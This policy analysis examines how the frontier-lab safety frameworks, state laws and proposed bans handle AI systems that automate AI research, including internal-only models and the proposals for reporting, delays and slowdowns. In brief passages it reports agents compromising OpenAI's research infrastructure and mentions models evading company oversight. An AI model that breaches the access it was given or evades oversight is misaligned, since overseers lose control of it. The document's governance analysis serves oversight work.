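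OpenAI's threshold is higher than Anthropic's. Its Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of self-improvement, at which the company would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, it would now have to take about four. A company progressing at three times its 2024 pace would be well past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's.

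A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, calls this limit too permissive and impossible to measure, since OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside group had evaluated. The post proposes that OpenAI halt when its models can succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person two months, measured by METR's benchmark and judged by an independent body. This rule would be clearer, but results on that benchmark appear to considerably overstate what agents do inside AI companies.

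Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also has two levels. A model reaches the lower one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher one if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. The company applies its safety reviews for these levels to large internal deployments as well as releases. The higher level resembles Anthropic's first route, but the word "substantially" in the lower one leaves Google more room for judgement than Anthropic's factor of two.

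### Twenty-five researchers on red lines

Before any company had reached a threshold like these, many AI researchers doubted that such thresholds could work well. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from elsewhere in the industry or from nonprofits.

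Most of the 25 saw the automation of AI research as a serious risk, though the reported counts differ. According to the paper's abstract, 20 named it among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues, using a chart in the same paper, report that 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two counts may come from different methods, because Field identified the themes in the transcripts while Claude sorted the answers for the charts.

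The interviewees were split on whether governments or companies should set red lines, meaning limits that trigger a major response. One of the three difficulties they raised was specifying the limit, because a precise one may no longer match the danger. One interviewee said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's revisions illustrate this, since each one fixed a case in which the wording no longer matched the danger.

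Verification was another difficulty. An employee of an AI company called it "a nightmare" to get people to show that they were following the rules, and some interviewees thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. The third difficulty was timing, because a limit could come too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. One interviewee expected any fixed limit chosen in 2025 to look silly in hindsight.

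A crude rule can still be better than none. A former employee of an AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everyone can see what the rule is and whether someone has bent it. But five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often before the interviewer had asked about it. According to the abstract, almost all interviewees favoured transparency-based measures.

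The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews are also more than a year old, and agents did much less of the research then.

### Models that stay inside the company

Any rule also has to cover the right models, and many rules apply only once a company releases a model to the public. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, ten expected AI companies to keep models that can do AI research for themselves. Four expected them to release such models, and six thought it would depend on the company or on what the government did. (The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected advanced models to be increasingly reserved for internal use.)

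In 12 interviews, people mentioned that releasing such a model would help competitors, and in ten they mentioned limited computing power. One interviewee suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by selling it to customers for much less. In ten interviews, people mentioned financial pressure to release the model, because AI companies need revenue and have to impress investors, which is harder with a secret product.

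The outcome may be a mixture of the two. One interviewee expected companies to keep their largest model for themselves and sell smaller, cheaper ones trained on its output. Suppose a company finishes a large model in March, uses it for research all year and releases only a smaller version in September. A rule that applies from release would require the company to test the smaller model in September, but nobody outside the company would have examined the large model used for research since March.

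This already happens to some extent. According to The Indian Express, the acceleration that METR measured came from internal models that Anthropic had not released. Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent high-profile incidents also involved models that were not yet public. Sarma and colleagues treat internal research agents as a security problem too, because they have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of one could subtly influence future AI systems.

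Anthropic's policy covers some of these models. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its regular reports must include any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But Anthropic decides which models qualify, and the policy is voluntary.

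California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. But the law defines catastrophic risk by harms such as mass deaths or very large damage, so faster AI research doesn't count unless the company links it to such a harm. The law requires a more detailed public report on a model only when the company releases that model.

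New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it should have much the same strengths and gaps.

The EU AI Act is weaker on reporting internal use, though its rules for released models are stricter in other ways. Its duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to companies that place a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before that. A company must notify the European Commission when it knows that a model meant for the market will exceed a set amount of training compute, which can be well before release. But the company has no clear duty to report that a model it uses only internally is doing much of its research.

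### Four ways to intervene

Governments could close this gap in several ways, from asking for information to banning the technology.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Developing leading models, at any pace | Government, with independent assessors |
| Delay before research use | Finishing a new model | Someone with access to records of internal use |
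| Coordinated slowdown | Progress faster than an agreed pace | Evaluators inside the companies, together with governments |
| Legal ban | A system's abilities, or AI that builds better AI | A new federal department |

Reporting duties have the widest support. In September, OpenAI called for a requirement that it and other companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wants Congress to make such measures part of mandatory national rules for the few companies with the most capable models. Lehane also wants companies to notify anyone whose systems their models break into during development or testing, whether or not those models are ever released.

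Sarma and colleagues point out that no company systematically reports how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI. Figures on AI's share of the work and the ideas are also missing. Regulators would need to define such figures carefully. On Anthropic's index, for instance, AI's share of the work more than triples if it includes tasks on which Claude only collaborates.

The main objection to reporting is that it doesn't slow anything down. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which its published measures of automation would trigger limits. Companies also worry that reports would help rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. Confidential reports to a government would address much of that concern, but outsiders would then have to trust the government to read them and act.

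A 2026 proposal by Lifland and colleagues, as described by Bodkin and colleagues, combines a cap on computing power for capabilities research with a compulsory wait before a company may use a new model for AI research. The wait would directly slow the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose a company takes four months to build each model with the help of the last one, and each new model makes research 30 percent faster. After 20 months and five generations, research is 3.7 times as fast as at the start. If the company has to wait six months before using each model, only two generations fit into the same period, and research is 1.7 times as fast.

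The wait would also give people time to study the new model before it influenced the next one. In the goblin case, OpenAI needed about four months to trace the habit to its source. But the rule would be hard to police, because a researcher can use the same model to answer emails or to debug a training run. An inspector would need records of what each model did, such as those Anthropic plans to keep. Regulators would also have to decide whether the rule should cover alignment research. Covering it would cut safety researchers off from the best model, but exempting it would give companies a reason to describe a lot of their work as alignment research.

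Companies may also respond to a limit by moving resources to work it doesn't cover, as OpenAI did over the summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August it further restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2 percent.

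That increase offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra accounted for roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restrictions reduced work on the model that worried OpenAI, as intended. But a rule meant to slow research overall would have to cover the computing power that companies move elsewhere.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

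In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies across the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also recently called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

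In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates the plan in three steps. First, companies would permanently embed outside evaluators, with access similar to employees'. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of AI together. Finally, the United States would seek an agreement on AI safety with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has committed to the first step regardless of what others do, and has begun working with such evaluators. For future legislation, Amodei suggests adding risk assessments, audits, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

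Permanent evaluators would improve on METR's eleven-week visit, especially if the company couldn't redact their main findings. A speed limit is harder to apply. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, is too uncertain to show whether the company would exceed a limit of two. The limit would probably have to apply to something easier to count, such as training compute or the number of agents doing research, and companies could then look for ways to progress faster without exceeding it.

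Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example of safety, and so induces others to race too. Amodei acknowledges this tension. Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before when he asked everyone to slow down. That is awkward, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong, because a company that fears falling behind can consistently want a rule that binds both itself and all its rivals.

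### The proposed ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further by prohibiting superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It was introduced in September 2026 and is not yet law. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would presumably decide which systems qualify. *Reason* magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If the list of precursors is that broad, the bill would restrict AI too early, whereas a company could approach OpenAI's threshold for years without consequences.

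In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. The ban would not affect most uses of AI, but its scope depends heavily on how recursive self-improvement is defined. Bodkin and colleagues quote Amodei as saying that it is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Lehane writes that the fully autonomous kind is not happening today. Both statements can be true, because Amodei includes cases in which people still direct the work. A ban that used his definition would outlaw much of what AI companies do now, while one that used Lehane's would apply only once people were no longer involved, when it might be too late to enforce.

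One objection to the slowdown, the ban and, to some extent, the delay is that they would give the lead to others. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it. If American companies were eight months ahead and halved their pace for a year while foreign rivals kept theirs, the rivals would gain six months and the lead would shrink to two. But if half of the rivals' progress came from copying the American companies' models, that half would slow too, and the lead would still be about five months.

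The downside of a slowdown therefore depends on how long it lasts, how large the lead is, how much rivals rely on the leaders and whether those rivals want to race. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese companies focus on making money from applications and that people there generally doubt an intelligence explosion will happen soon. That was one person's impression in 2025, and companies may change their minds if AI-driven research succeeds elsewhere. An agreement between the two governments would reduce the worry on both sides, but each would need a way to check the other's internal research. So far they have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
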